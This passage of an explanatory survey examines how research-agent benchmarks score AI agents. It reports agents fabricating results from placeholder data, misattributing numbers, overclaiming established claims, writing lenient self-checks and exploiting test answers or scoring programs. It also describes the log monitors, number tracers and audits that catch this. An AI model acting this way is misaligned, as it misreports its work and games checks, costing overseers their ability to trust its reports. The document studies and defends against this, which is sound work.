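A reviewer who has the code must still decide what the experiments should have shown. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides this before any agent starts. It takes a published paper, called the anchor, and lists the claims that a project on the same question must establish, with a success criterion for each.

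Their main anchor is SPINT, a 2025 paper on predicting movement from recordings of brain activity when the set of recorded neurons changes between sessions. It yields ten required claims, four about the method and six about its results. For example, reordering the neurons may change the output by at most 0.00001, the method must beat every named baseline on all three subjects, and it must keep at least 60% of its original score with only 20% of the neurons.

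An agent gets a description of the problem and the core idea, the data, one graphics processor and up to 72 hours. It works through seven stages, and LLM judges score each stage with a rubric. A weighted sum then gives the overall score:

$$0.3\,D+0.5\,E+0.2\,A$$

Here *D* combines the first four stages, *E* is the experiment score, and *A* combines the last two. The next table gives the results by stage on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure is an average over two runs and two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

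| Stage | Share of overall score | Average of nine systems | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 6% | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| Research claims | 6% | 51.7 | 66.2 |
| Method design | 9% | 70.1 | 88.3 |
| Experiment planning | 9% | 51.6 | 72.9 |
| Experiments | 50% | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Analysis of results | 8% | 45.9 | 70.6 |
| Paper writing | 12% | 45.6 | 73.1 |
| Overall | 100% | 48.5 | 70.6 |

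Under these weights, a well-written paper can't make up for missing experiments. A perfect write-up earns only 12 points, and an agent with no points for experiments and full marks for everything else would get 50.

All nine systems scored lower on the experiments than on design and planning. The experiment score has four equal parts, and on average the systems scored highest on writing the necessary code (56.8) and lowest on the quality of the results (26.8). Extra research software around the model didn't help. Of five systems using GPT-5.5, plain Codex scored highest, ahead of two that added research skills to Codex and two with their own research procedures.

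### Reported and confirmed success

The agents also kept a log of which claims they thought they had established. In the first run, four of the nine systems reported success on eight claims. According to Claude Opus 5, none of the nine met more than four:

| System | Claims reported as established | Required claims met |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 3 |
| ARIS (Codex with research skills), GPT-5.5 | 8 | 1 |
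| Orchestra (Codex with research skills), GPT-5.5 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 2 | 3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining two systems reported none and met none. Overclaiming was common but not universal, and two other systems reported less than they had achieved.

The gap also overstates how wrong the agents were about their own work. In a full run, an agent never sees the required claims or their criteria, so it writes its own claims, which may be narrower. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, logged a success after testing its method with 70% of the neurons, but the required test used 20%.

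Jiang and colleagues also ran each stage separately, using the anchor paper's version of the earlier stages as input, which gave the agents the required claims and an experiment plan. Under the same judge, Codex with GPT-5.5 met seven claims instead of one, Claude Code eight instead of one, and Kimi Code seven instead of three. So these agents could carry out most of the experiments when given a plan, but on their own they often chose different or easier ones. Choosing an easier test is a real weakness in research, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge would also have rejected an equally valid alternative to the anchor paper's test.

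The two judges ranked the nine systems almost identically, in contrast to the reversal in MLR-Bench, but their scores were far apart. Opus 5 counted 14 of the 90 required claims as met in the first run, while GPT-6 Astra counted only 5. For the second run of Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 gave an overall score of 92.3 and GPT-6 Astra gave 63.5. These results show no sign that GPT-6 Astra favoured its own model.

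The 92.3 also includes full marks for claim completion, which the rubric allows only if every criterion is met, even though Opus 5, which gave those marks, separately judged that only three of the ten claims were met. A detailed rubric doesn't prevent this kind of error, but a simple program could catch it by comparing the marks with the verdicts.

Results were very different on a second anchor paper, FITS, which presents a small model for forecasting time series and yields eleven required claims. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol met all eleven, while Codex with GPT-6 Astra, the best system on the first task, met none. The eight systems tested met 25 of 88 in total. These figures come from one run and one judge. Oddly, DeepScientist got credit for four claims but scored 0 for running its code, which the rubric defines as "no credible execution".

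Experiments scored lower on average than design and planning for both anchor papers, which makes that finding more credible. Two papers are far too few to show which system is best or how often agents can establish the claims of a typical paper. Both papers were also public before the runs, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Judgment by people who had worked on the question

Some agents stopped long before their time ran out. In the first run on SPINT, Codex with GPT-5.5 finished all seven stages in 18 minutes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported similar behaviour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a study that used expert judges and gave the agents far more money.

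In a method called *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on detecting when new data in a table differ from a model's usual data. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose scaffold, OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and additional credits for graphics processors.

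The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. The only technical problem the team had to fix for them was a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were poor. On NeurIPS's scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

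The logs show how the agents arrived at such weak results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, usually after small experiments that couldn't have shown whether those goals were achievable, and never fundamentally changed direction again. Both also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

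Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Rejecting both papers doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise bad research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. This is the same problem as with the program that gives every paper a 5. A first check would be to show the reviewer the two human papers without saying who wrote them.

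The human grades have weaknesses too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. Blind review would remove some of these biases but add a lot of noise. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Bias probably doesn't explain scores this low. The team had given the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly, but the results were still hard to read. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The excess length is trivial to fix and is weak evidence of research ability, unlike the hasty choice of method.

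The team repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and the agent made nearly all the same mistakes. This makes it less likely that the mistakes were due to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8. But the evidence still comes from only two questions, because each one needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days on a review. Both questions were also demanding, so the agents' failures don't show how often they would succeed on more routine ones.

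## Detecting fabricated and misreported results

According to the LLM judge in *MLR-Bench*, the coding agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of its ten tasks. A paper's reviewers would usually assume that such results came from real experiments.

### Invented results in MLR-Bench

The agent's instructions forbade fake data, but it often broke this rule after an error, such as a program crash or a software library failing to install.

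In one case, the paper reported values of R², a measure of how closely predictions match the data, that a human reviewer found unrealistic. The judge, which could also read the code, marked the results as invalid too. The developers then checked the agent's logs and found that it had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead.

The reviewer could spot this only because the numbers were implausible. Another reviewer objected to a paper in which random sampling scored 0.65 instead of about 0.5, but an invented score of 0.51 would have seemed plausible.

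MLR-Bench suggests that the agent favours output that looks complete over output that is correct. Other parts of the instructions may have encouraged this. They told the agent to debug its script until it ran without errors, to produce tables and figures comparing the new method with baselines, and to write its summary after all experiments had been "successfully completed". They asked for a discussion of limitations, but didn't explain what to submit if the agent couldn't get the experiment to work.

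The result of eight out of ten comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%. The agent's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025.

In a second analysis, two LLM judges looked for four kinds of error in papers from MLR-Agent and the AI Scientist-v2, and human annotators checked what the judges had flagged. For both systems, more than half of the ten papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the agent hadn't implemented. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited works that were wrong or didn't exist. The annotators could reject false alarms, but they had no systematic way to find errors that both judges had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

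### Four ways to report a false result

The invented paper about cats and dogs can illustrate how false results differ. Suppose an agent reports that the new loss reaches 82% accuracy, compared with 80% for the old one. The 82% could be wrong or misleading in several ways:

- *Fabrication*: No experiment produced the number. The training run crashed, and the agent typed in 82% or wrote a program that generates it.
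- *Misattribution*: An experiment did produce 82%, but for something else, such as the training pictures instead of the test pictures.
- *Departure from the protocol*: The number comes from the right program, but the agent trained on a tenth of the pictures and reported using all of them.
- *Selective reporting*: The agent trained the model ten times, got between 78% and 82%, and reported only the best run.

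Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied departures from the protocol. They built a system that reproduces machine-learning papers and audits its own work, and used it for 30 long runs in 12 areas of machine learning. The code ran in 93% of them, but the team still found five types of failure. Some agents used less data or shorter training without reporting it. Others replaced a component that wouldn't work with a lookup table or an *oracle*, a function that already contains the answer. The 93% therefore doesn't measure how often the programs tested the paper's idea.

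Using less data is misreporting only if the agent conceals it, and MLR-Bench's instructions recommend it for large datasets. Yu and colleagues also describe experiments that were too small to show a method's advantage, from which the agent concluded that the method doesn't work. That conclusion is wrong even if the paper gives the exact size of the experiment.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, as an example of selective reporting. The agents in the study trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection, although their logs show that they were aware of it. Once Epoch AI removed the selection that its rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

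### Integrity failures by 2026 models

Newer models still misreport their work, but the best do so much less often. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 papers failed the integrity check, and Lee and colleagues sorted the violations into seven overlapping categories. The table shows how many of each model's 15 papers fell into each of the three most common categories.

| Model | Failed the check | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict the records | Claimed work not done |
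|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A paper fails if it violates a single criterion, but this strictness doesn't explain most of the failures. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on nine each, and the other six models still passed on none.

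Blatant cheating was rare, with only two papers presenting hard-coded numbers as computed results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the judge's verdicts and found that the criterion for agreement between paper and code failed 52% of the time, compared with 1% for the criterion about hard-coded values. Typical violations were small misstatements. One paper reported 400 epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

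They then checked individual numbers by hand. They drew 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. After they had excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained:

| Verdict | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| The files contain this value only for something else | 47 |
| The files don't support this value | 6 |

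Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, or 81% after weighting to correct for how the sample was chosen. In one case, the agent reported a standard deviation as the error itself. In others, it reported the baseline's result as the new method's or presented a single run as the average of three. One reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

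Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than invention. Their evidence supports this for decimal numbers and percentages, but it misses two important kinds of false claim. They excluded whole numbers, so a false claim to have run ten seeds couldn't enter the sample. They also counted a number as traceable if a results file contained it for the right quantity, so invented results could pass if the agent had written a program that makes up data, as in MLR-Bench.

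Papers written by humans also contain such errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of them.

### Watching the agent's log

EXP-Bench checks the agents' logs before anyone runs the submitted code. As Kon and colleagues describe it, the LLM that monitors the logs looks for three things:

- opening the original paper
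- using Git, the program that manages versions of code, to switch to another version of the repository
- using fake, hard-coded or placeholder data instead of running the experiment

The rule about Git matters because a copied repository usually includes its history, which an agent could use to restore the scripts that the benchmark had masked. If the monitor finds a violation, it also checks the log for a possible cause, such as a crash or the model's refusal to do the task.

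Such a monitor can catch cheating that leaves no trace in the final code, such as looking at the answer. It can miss anything the log doesn't record, and it may misread the log. Programmers often test a script on dummy data before the real run, so the monitor has to determine which data produced the final result. Kon and colleagues don't report how often its verdicts match a person's.

Preventing cheating is more reliable than detecting it, where prevention is possible. If the designers deleted the repository's history before the run, the agent couldn't restore anything from it, and nobody would have to check whether it had tried.

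### Running the code again

EXP-Bench next runs the code of the remaining submissions in a clean container, as PaperBench does. This catches results typed into a table, programs that never worked, and programs that worked only because of a file left over from earlier attempts.

Rerunning a program does little to expose simulated results. With a fixed random seed, the program prints the same invented accuracy every time, say 82%, so the rerun appears to confirm it. A grader could catch some of these programs by changing the input. If the grader shuffles the cat and dog labels in the training data, the accuracy in a real experiment should drop to about chance, while a program that invents its results would still report 82%.

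Rerunning the code also doesn't reveal that a paper misdescribes the experiment. A program that trains a model on a tenth of the data gives the same result again, and a recomputed standard deviation stays the same, however the paper describes them. To find these errors, someone has to compare the paper with the code and records.

### Tracing each number to its source

Automatically searching the agent's files for every number in the paper catches few unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepted 87% to 95% of them, because most occur somewhere in the files.

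They therefore built a checker that also compares the context of a number in the paper with its context in the files. Let *C* be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the label, line and file name of a matching entry. The score is

$$s=\frac{\lvert C\cap E\rvert}{\sqrt{\lvert C\cup E\rvert}\,\sqrt{\lvert C\rvert}}$$

The numerator is the number of words that both sets share. Suppose the sentence has eight words, the entry has four, and they share three. Together they contain nine different words, so the score is 3/(√9 × √8), or about 0.35. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

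The checker also tests whether the match could be a coincidence. It creates up to ten decoys by slightly changing the number's last digits, then scores each the same way. For 0.8749, the decoys include 0.8747 and 0.8751. The checker certifies the number only if every decoy scores lower. In one paper, 0.8749 was an entropy, and the best matching entry had the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the number passed. In another, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

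The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and people had judged 78 of those 85 (92%) traceable. But it certifies only about a third of all correct numbers. Most of the numbers it doesn't certify are correct, so a benchmark that treated them as false would wrongly flag many agents.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, made the opposite kind of error by accepting too many numbers. It recognised 95% of the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. When both methods were applied to results that hadn't been used for tuning, they agreed on 52 numbers, and 51 of those were correct. People could then concentrate on the numbers where the two methods disagreed.

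Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 complete papers. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven models. They attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the correct numbers for Sol and about half for the other models combined.

That argument is weak because they had deliberately drawn about 40% of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which pushes the share towards a similar value for every model. A checker that found only half of Sol's correct numbers could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. Some of the gap may therefore come from clearer labels in the OpenAI models' files, which help an auditor but don't make the results more accurate.

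The results for Opus 5.5 suggest a weakness in the LLM judge. The judge rated Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge applies only about 2.4 number-tracing criteria per paper, so an agent can do well by getting its main results right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they didn't label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm it.

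### Auditing the whole run

Tracing numbers doesn't show whether an agent tuned its method on the test data or presented an old idea as new. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) audits the entire record of a run, from the first idea to the finished paper, for 14 types of violation. One model, GLM-5.3, reads the record segment by segment and proposes violations with evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol then checks each proposal and looks for violations that GLM-5.3 missed. Ordinary software checks the evidence the models cite and ensures that they cover every segment.

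To test the audit, 17 experienced AI researchers annotated 60 runs of about 800 steps each. The audit found 83.3% of the violations the researchers marked, and 87.1% of the violations it reported matched one of theirs. The other 12.9% count as false alarms, although some may be real violations that the researchers overlooked.

Siow and colleagues don't say how often the audit reported a violation where the researchers had found none, but their other figures imply a rate of about 7%. They compared the audit's findings with the researchers' for each of 14 violation types in each of the 60 runs, or 840 cases. The researchers had found no violation in about 520 cases, and the audit reported one in about 35 of those. Because the audit checks all 14 types in every run, a run without any violations would have about a 62% chance of getting at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

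The audit flagged violations in 299 of 300 new runs, which covered six combinations of model and scaffold. False alarms alone could account for many of the flagged runs, so the average of 13 violations per run is more informative than the number of runs flagged. More than half of the violations involved misreported work or inflated contributions, but the count also includes faults far milder than inventing data.

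In tasks adapted from MLE-bench, the team left the test answers in a folder that the agents could open, but told them not to use it for developing their methods. The audit found that agents exploited the test cases or the scoring program in 88% of these runs. Keeping the answers on another machine would prevent most of this, so the figure only measures how often agents cheat when they have access.

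When the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna ran the audit instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, false alarms were rarer, but the audit found only about 54% of the violations.

In a second version of RIDAR, GLM-5.3 follows the agent during the run and sends it feedback about violations. When the agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open so that GLM-5.3 can review the remaining steps and request corrections. In 60 pairs of runs on the same tasks, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

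The drop was largest for open-ended projects, and much of it came from fewer false or misleading citations and less misreporting. These problems are relatively easy to correct at the end, unlike a choice of method based on test results. The measurement also favours the intervention somewhat, because GLM-5.3 generated the feedback and was also used in the final audit. Agents may have fixed the problems that this particular model detects.

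In eight pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the one without. The live audit missed 85% of the 67 violations left in the eight runs with feedback, partly because it works without a second model and partly because some violations become apparent only from the complete record. For another 10%, time ran out before the feedback reached the agent. Agents rarely ignored feedback they received.

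### Plans and records made beforehand

An auditor needs a clear statement of what the agent was supposed to do. Yu and colleagues' system writes this down before the experiment starts, in a file that lists the required components, dataset, training, baselines and metrics. If a program runs out of memory on 256 × 256-pixel images, an agent without such constraints might shrink them to 64 × 64 and continue. The system allows only changes that leave the experiment intact, such as processing fewer images at once.

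Afterwards, it runs three checks. The first compares the results with the published ones, the second looks for shortcuts in the logic, and the third compares the program's structure with that of the reference method. If the agent has replaced a network with a dummy, the program should fail the structural check. But the combined score requires passing all three checks, so, as in EXP-Bench, a faithful experiment also fails if its result differs from the published one.

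Plans also help only if someone compares the finished work with them. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. The model then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found similarly lenient self-checks in 58.

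Lee and colleagues required agents to submit records with the paper, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation and a separate training log for each random seed. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. This makes the results harder to verify, but it doesn't show that they were false.

The easiest improvement may be to stop agents from copying numbers by hand. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend storing results in files, each with a descriptive label, and inserting numbers into the paper directly from those files. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw. This method wouldn't stop an agent from inserting the wrong entry or filling the file with invented data.

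### How to score a caught cheat

When a benchmark detects that an agent cheated on a task, it can count the attempt as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 of 70) if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes.

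METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on which of three rules METR used for attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

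A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can be more sensitive to the scoring rule than its success rate is. Suppose the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If a lenient rule adds 30 points at every length, the time horizon increases by three doublings and becomes eight times as long.

Leaving out the cheating attempts rewards an agent that cheats only on tasks it can't solve. In the example above, the agent could raise its score from 40% to 57% this way without solving any more tasks. EXP-Bench discards flagged submissions before it runs any code, so its scores for executed tasks could be inflated in the same way.

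Counting an attempt as a failure when the agent is caught cheating is the better default, because the agent hasn't shown that it can do the task. But if the detector is imperfect, this rule also fails some honest attempts. A benchmark should publish the share of flagged attempts and show how the score changes under the other rules. If the ranking stays the same, the choice of rule matters little.

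### Credit for an honest failure

Many benchmarks give an agent nothing for reporting that its experiment didn't work. Suppose a fabricated result earns 1 point if nobody notices, and costs *c* points if the grader detects it, which happens with probability *q*. An honest report of failure earns *h* points. Honesty then has the higher expected score if

$$h>(1-q)-qc$$

If the grader catches 83% of fabrications, as RIDAR did with violations in general, and there is no penalty, an honest report has to score more than 0.17 points to beat a fabricated one on average. With a penalty of 0.25 points for each fabrication caught, an honest report does better on average even if it scores zero.

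An agent under test may not calculate its expected score this way. The incentive matters more if developers use the scores to train agents, as MLR-Bench proposes for its judge, because training could then reinforce fabrications that the judge misses.

The main objection to giving credit is that agents might give up too early. Lee and colleagues found that in 34 of the 64 submissions they examined, the agent noticed it hadn't met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed its efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test transfer. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper anyway. Admitting the failures was far better than inventing a success, but the result still wasn't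 what the scientist had asked for.

A benchmark that scores honesty and success separately does not have to trade one against the other. *Into the Unknown* grades integrity, completeness and scientific success independently, so a truthful paper about a failed method can pass the integrity check without passing the others. The completeness score is necessary because an agent can easily avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing. For the same reason, credit for an honest failure should require evidence of a serious attempt, such as logs of the failed runs and of what the agent tried next.

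A benchmark should also treat a negative finding differently from a crashed program. If a sound experiment shows that the new loss for cats and dogs brings no improvement, the agent has answered the question and should get full marks. About half of the research directions in *Into the Unknown* are exploratory, so an agent can give a good answer without beating a baseline. In one, the agent investigates how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

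## Telling an agent's failure from a faulty task

An agent that honestly reports failure may have done nothing wrong. The paper it was asked to reproduce may leave out a setting, or its published number may be wrong. If a benchmark counts every failure against the agent, its scores reflect the quality of the tasks as well as the agent's skill.

A correct attempt at reproduction can fail for at least six reasons, and each needs its own check:

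| Cause of the failure | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The paper leaves out a detail | Compare the paper with the authors' code, then give the agent the missing detail and let it try again |
| A software library or dataset has vanished | Build the environment from scratch and run the authors' code in it, and repeat this before each round of testing |
| The hardware differs | Run the authors' code on the machine the agent will use |
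| The result varies with the random seed | Run the authors' code with several seeds and measure the spread |
| The original result is wrong | Have people repeat the study independently, with new data if possible |
| The grader rejects a valid answer | Grade correct solutions that differ from the authors', and read the failed attempts |

### Running the reference solution first

The standard precaution is a *reference run*. Before testing any agent, the designers put the reference solution where the agent's work would go and grade it the same way. The solution should run in the same container, on the same hardware and under the same time limit as the agent's work. If the reference solution needs three hours, an agent can't fairly be expected to finish in 40 minutes.

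For the speedrun benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran every human record three times on their own cluster, and the times closely matched the published ones. Without this check, a small difference in hardware could have distorted the scores. If the cluster had been 5% slower than the competition's machine, an agent that perfectly reproduced the improvement from 3.142 to 2.992 minutes would have produced a script that took 3.142 minutes to run. Its FSR, measured against the published times, would have been zero.

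The reference runs also confirmed that the PyTorch upgrade, which had cut the published time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, could not be used as a task. Zhao and colleagues didn't know which older version the competitors had used, so they ran the earlier scripts with the newer version too, which left no speedup on that cluster for an agent to recover.

EXP-Bench did this only for the tasks that had matching scripts. For the rest, people only compared the question with the paper, which doesn't show that anyone can obtain the expected answer with the materials provided. A benchmark with such tasks should report scores on them separately.

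A task can have faults that a successful reference run doesn't reveal. The authors' code contains any detail that the paper omits, so it succeeds where a careful reader of the paper would fail. It also passes tests that require its own arbitrary choices, such as the name of a function. And if a bug in the code produced the published number, running the code will reproduce the same wrong number.

### How much disagreement to allow

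Correct code rarely gives exactly the published number, so the grader needs a tolerance. Suppose the paper about cats and dogs reports 82% accuracy, and the correct method's results are normally distributed across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In practice, the benchmark's designers should estimate this spread from reference runs.

Suppose the grader accepts any accuracy within 2 points of the published 82%. The table shows how often a correct re-implementation would fail, depending on how the grader uses repeated runs and whether the published figure is an average over many seeds or comes from a single run.

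| Rule | Published figure averages many runs | Published figure is a single run |
|---|---|---|
| One run must be within 2 points | 4.6% | 15.7% |
| All three runs must be within 2 points | 13.0% | 35% |
| The average of three runs must be within 2 points | 0.05% | 8.3% |

A published figure from a single run may also be high or low by chance. If each run has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points, so a gap of more than 2 points is fairly common. Averaging three of the agent's runs reduces its share of this noise. Requiring all three to pass makes a correct program more likely to be rejected by chance, because it has three chances to fail.

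A 2-point tolerance is still a poor choice for this paper. The old loss gives 80% on average, which is right at the edge of the accepted range, so an agent that implements the old method by mistake passes about half the time. Averaging more runs doesn't change that unless the tolerance shrinks too. A tolerance that accepts 95% of correct re-implementations is

$$d=1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

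where σ is the standard deviation across seeds, *n* is the number of runs of the agent's code, and *m* is the number of runs behind the published figure. With three runs and a published figure that averages many, *d* is 1.13 points. The old loss then passes only about 7% of the time.

If the published figure comes from a single run, the tolerance *d* can't fall below 1.96 points, however often the grader runs the agent's code. The designers can get below that limit by running the reference solution ten times and using the average as the target. With three runs of the agent's code, *d* is then 1.29 points.

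The formula assumes that σ is known. If the designers estimate it from only three runs, they need a much larger multiplier, such as the 4.30 in CORE-Bench's formula. They also need wider tolerances if a task requires several results to match, because each result gives a correct program another chance to fail.

### Gaps in the paper or errors by the agent

Identifying what a paper omits requires comparing it with its code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) automated this comparison for 48 papers in economics and political science. The agents had to re-implement the analyses without the original code.

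The Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of social-science papers, had already reproduced all 48 papers by running the original code, so a mismatch couldn't come from a disagreement between the code and the published tables. This selection excluded many of the institute's 109 papers, because only 59 reproduced perfectly and some of those lacked usable data or tables.

A language model described each paper's methods without the results and copied its tables with the numbers removed. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a Python program to fill in each table. It never saw the paper, because agents in early trials often copied the published results when they could see them. Ordinary software then compared the agent's numbers with the published ones, cell by cell.

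GPT-5.4 in OpenCode was the most accurate of the seven combinations of model and scaffold that the team tested in spring 2026. It gave the right sign for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, which measure how strongly one quantity is associated with another. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. Over 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. But if missing coefficients count as failures, its share of correct signs drops to 74%, just below the 75% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

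For tables that matched poorly, GPT-5.4 in Codex compared the agent's program with the authors' code and described the differences behind the wrong numbers. An LLM auditor then looked for the point at which the necessary information had been lost:

- The published materials lack some of the data.
- The paper leaves out something the authors' code does, or contradicts it.
- The paper contains the detail, but the extracted description of the methods doesn't.
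- The description contains the detail, but the agent didn't follow it.

One paper's dataset codes Democrats as 200, but the paper doesn't document this. Claude Code assumed Democrats were coded as 100 and got less accurate results than OpenCode with GPT-5.4, which assumed 200. The auditor attributed the error to the paper.

Gaps and contradictions in the papers caused the most differences overall, followed by the agents' own errors. For the strongest agents, their own errors caused a fairly small share. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to automated reproduction may be how researchers document their methods rather than what the models can do.

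The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a failure can result from both an incomplete paper and an agent that handles incomplete papers badly. All the agents worked from the same papers, but the number of differences attributed to the papers varied from agent to agent because some agents guessed the missing details correctly. An experienced researcher can often fill such gaps by inspecting the data or knowing what is usual in the field.

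The auditor's verdicts also look inconsistent. For one table that Kohler and colleagues use as an example, the original paper used a complex method to estimate how much of an effect works through an intermediate factor. All seven combinations used a simpler one. The auditor attributed this to the paper in six cases and to the agent in the seventh, Claude Code, although all seven had the same description of the methods.

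A more direct test is to supply the missing detail and run the agent again, as SciReplicate-Bench did. If the agent then succeeds, the missing detail was at least part of the cause, but if it still fails, something else is wrong too.

Some of the disagreements came from the comparison itself. Kohler and colleagues informally inspected the coefficients that were furthest off and found that most had a problem with units, such as a paper reporting dollars when the dataset was in cents. A grader can detect this by checking whether all the numbers in a column are off by the same factor. The study's letter grades correct for mismatches by powers of ten, but its comparison of coefficients with confidence intervals missed many of them.

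The team ran two of the agents from scratch three times on 20 papers. Estimates of the same coefficient from two attempts by the same agent differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error about half the time. The grade for a whole table was more stable, varying by at most one letter for over 80% of tables. An agent writes a new program in each attempt, so this variation comes from its choices as well as from random seeds. Rerunning one finished program would show only the effect of the seeds.

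### Claims that failed to replicate

Because Kohler and colleagues used only verified papers, their study can't show whether an agent would recognise a false result. CORE-Bench has the same limitation. If every claim in a benchmark is sound, a program that answers "confirmed" each time without running anything gets every verdict right.

Suppose an agent confirms 95% of sound claims but also 60% of false ones. It would score 95% on a benchmark containing only sound claims. In a literature where half the claims are false, about 39% of the claims it confirmed would be false. Only a benchmark that includes false claims can measure how often the agent confirms them.

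*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human teams had already tested each claim on new data for SCORE, a US research programme on the credibility of published findings. The teams set their criteria in advance, typically a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in the original study. Twenty of the 39 claims met the criteria.

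The agent has to extract the details of the claim, search for new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim meets the criteria. In the main experiment, it had the replication data and existing analysis code, which it had to translate into Python if necessary. GPT-4o scored the execution and the interpretation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Execution | Interpretation | Verdicts that matched the human team's |
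|---|---|---|---|
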